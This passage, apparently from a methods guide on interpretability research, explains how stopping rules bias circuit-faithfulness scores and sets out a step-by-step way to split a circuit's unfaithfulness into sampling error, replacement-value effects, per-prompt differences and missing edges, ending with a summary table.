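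Suppose a search adds edges in steps that each raise the true score by 1 point, and stops as soon as the measured score reaches 80%. The measurement errors are independent at each circuit size and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the returned circuit has a measured score of 81.3% and a true score of 79.9%, so the measured remainder is 1.3 points too small. In about a third of searches, the true score is below 80%.

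In practice, circuits of different sizes share part of their error because they are all tested on the same prompts. Shared error makes the search stop too early on easy prompts and too late on hard ones, and these effects roughly cancel over many searches. The optimistic bias comes from errors that differ between sizes. It grows with the number of sizes tried, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.

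Rai and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparisons by fixing every circuit at 5% of the edges, but Wu and colleagues used a cut-off to choose the circuit size when comparing templates. Their circuits would probably have slightly higher unfaithfulness on new prompts, though this matters little for their main result, which was about overlap. Neither group measured this difference. In *The Validation Gap*, the stopping rule guaranteed a remainder of at most one point on the prompts used in the search.

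The solution is to use three sets of prompts, one to rank the edges, one to choose the size and one to calculate the score.

### Dividing the remainder step by step

1. **Fix the circuit and score it on new prompts.** This removes selection optimism. Suppose the score is 87%, which leaves 13 points.

2. **Calculate the standard error by template.** Here it is 4.1 points. If the interval for the remainder includes zero, the next step is to add templates, because there may be nothing to divide.

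3. **Repeat the draw on the same prompts.** Two runs are enough for a correlation, and five to ten give steadier averages for each prompt. Save the logits, so that any loss can be calculated both ways.

4. **Change the replacement values.** Enlarge the reference set until the score stops rising, then try constants fitted on other prompts. Suppose the score rises to 91% on the same test prompts. Then 4 of the 13 points depend on the replacement values, and the paired bootstrap gives an error bar for that figure.

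5. **Separate the prompts.** Average each prompt's gap over the draws and compare the averages across templates and slot words. Nine points may mean that the circuit loses 9% everywhere, or that it loses 45% on a fifth of the prompts and nothing on the rest.

6. **Restore omitted edges.** Start with the prompts whose gaps remain large, find edges that close them, and test those edges on new prompts against the same number of random edges. If they raise the score from 91% to 97%, they account for 6 of the 9 points. The last 3 points have no known source.

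The boundary between steps 4 and 6 depends partly on definitions. If a fitted constant improves the score, some researchers may conclude that the old replacement value distorted the model's computation, and others that the circuit needs the constant and should include it. Reporting the replacement values with the score lets readers decide between these interpretations.

| Component | More prompts from the same templates | More draws | More templates | What persists |
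|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error from words | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks | Nothing |
| Sampling error from templates | No change | No change | Shrinks | Nothing, if the templates represent the task |
| Error from separate draws, in an average of logits | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Nothing |
| Extra loss from random replacements | No change | Shrinks only if logits are averaged first | No change | The influence of the omitted edges |
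| Bias from a small reference set | No change | Shrinks if the reference set grows | No change | Any bias in the average itself |
| Misleading replacement values | No change | No change | No change | All of it, until the replacement changes |
| Selection optimism | Shrinks if they help choose the circuit | Shrinks slightly if they help choose the circuit | Shrinks if they help choose the circuit | Some of it, until new prompts supply the score |
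| Real differences between prompts | Easier to measure | Easier to measure | Easier to measure | The reproducible spread |
| Computation the circuit lacks | Easier to measure | Easier to measure | Easier to measure | All of it, until the circuit includes the missing edges |
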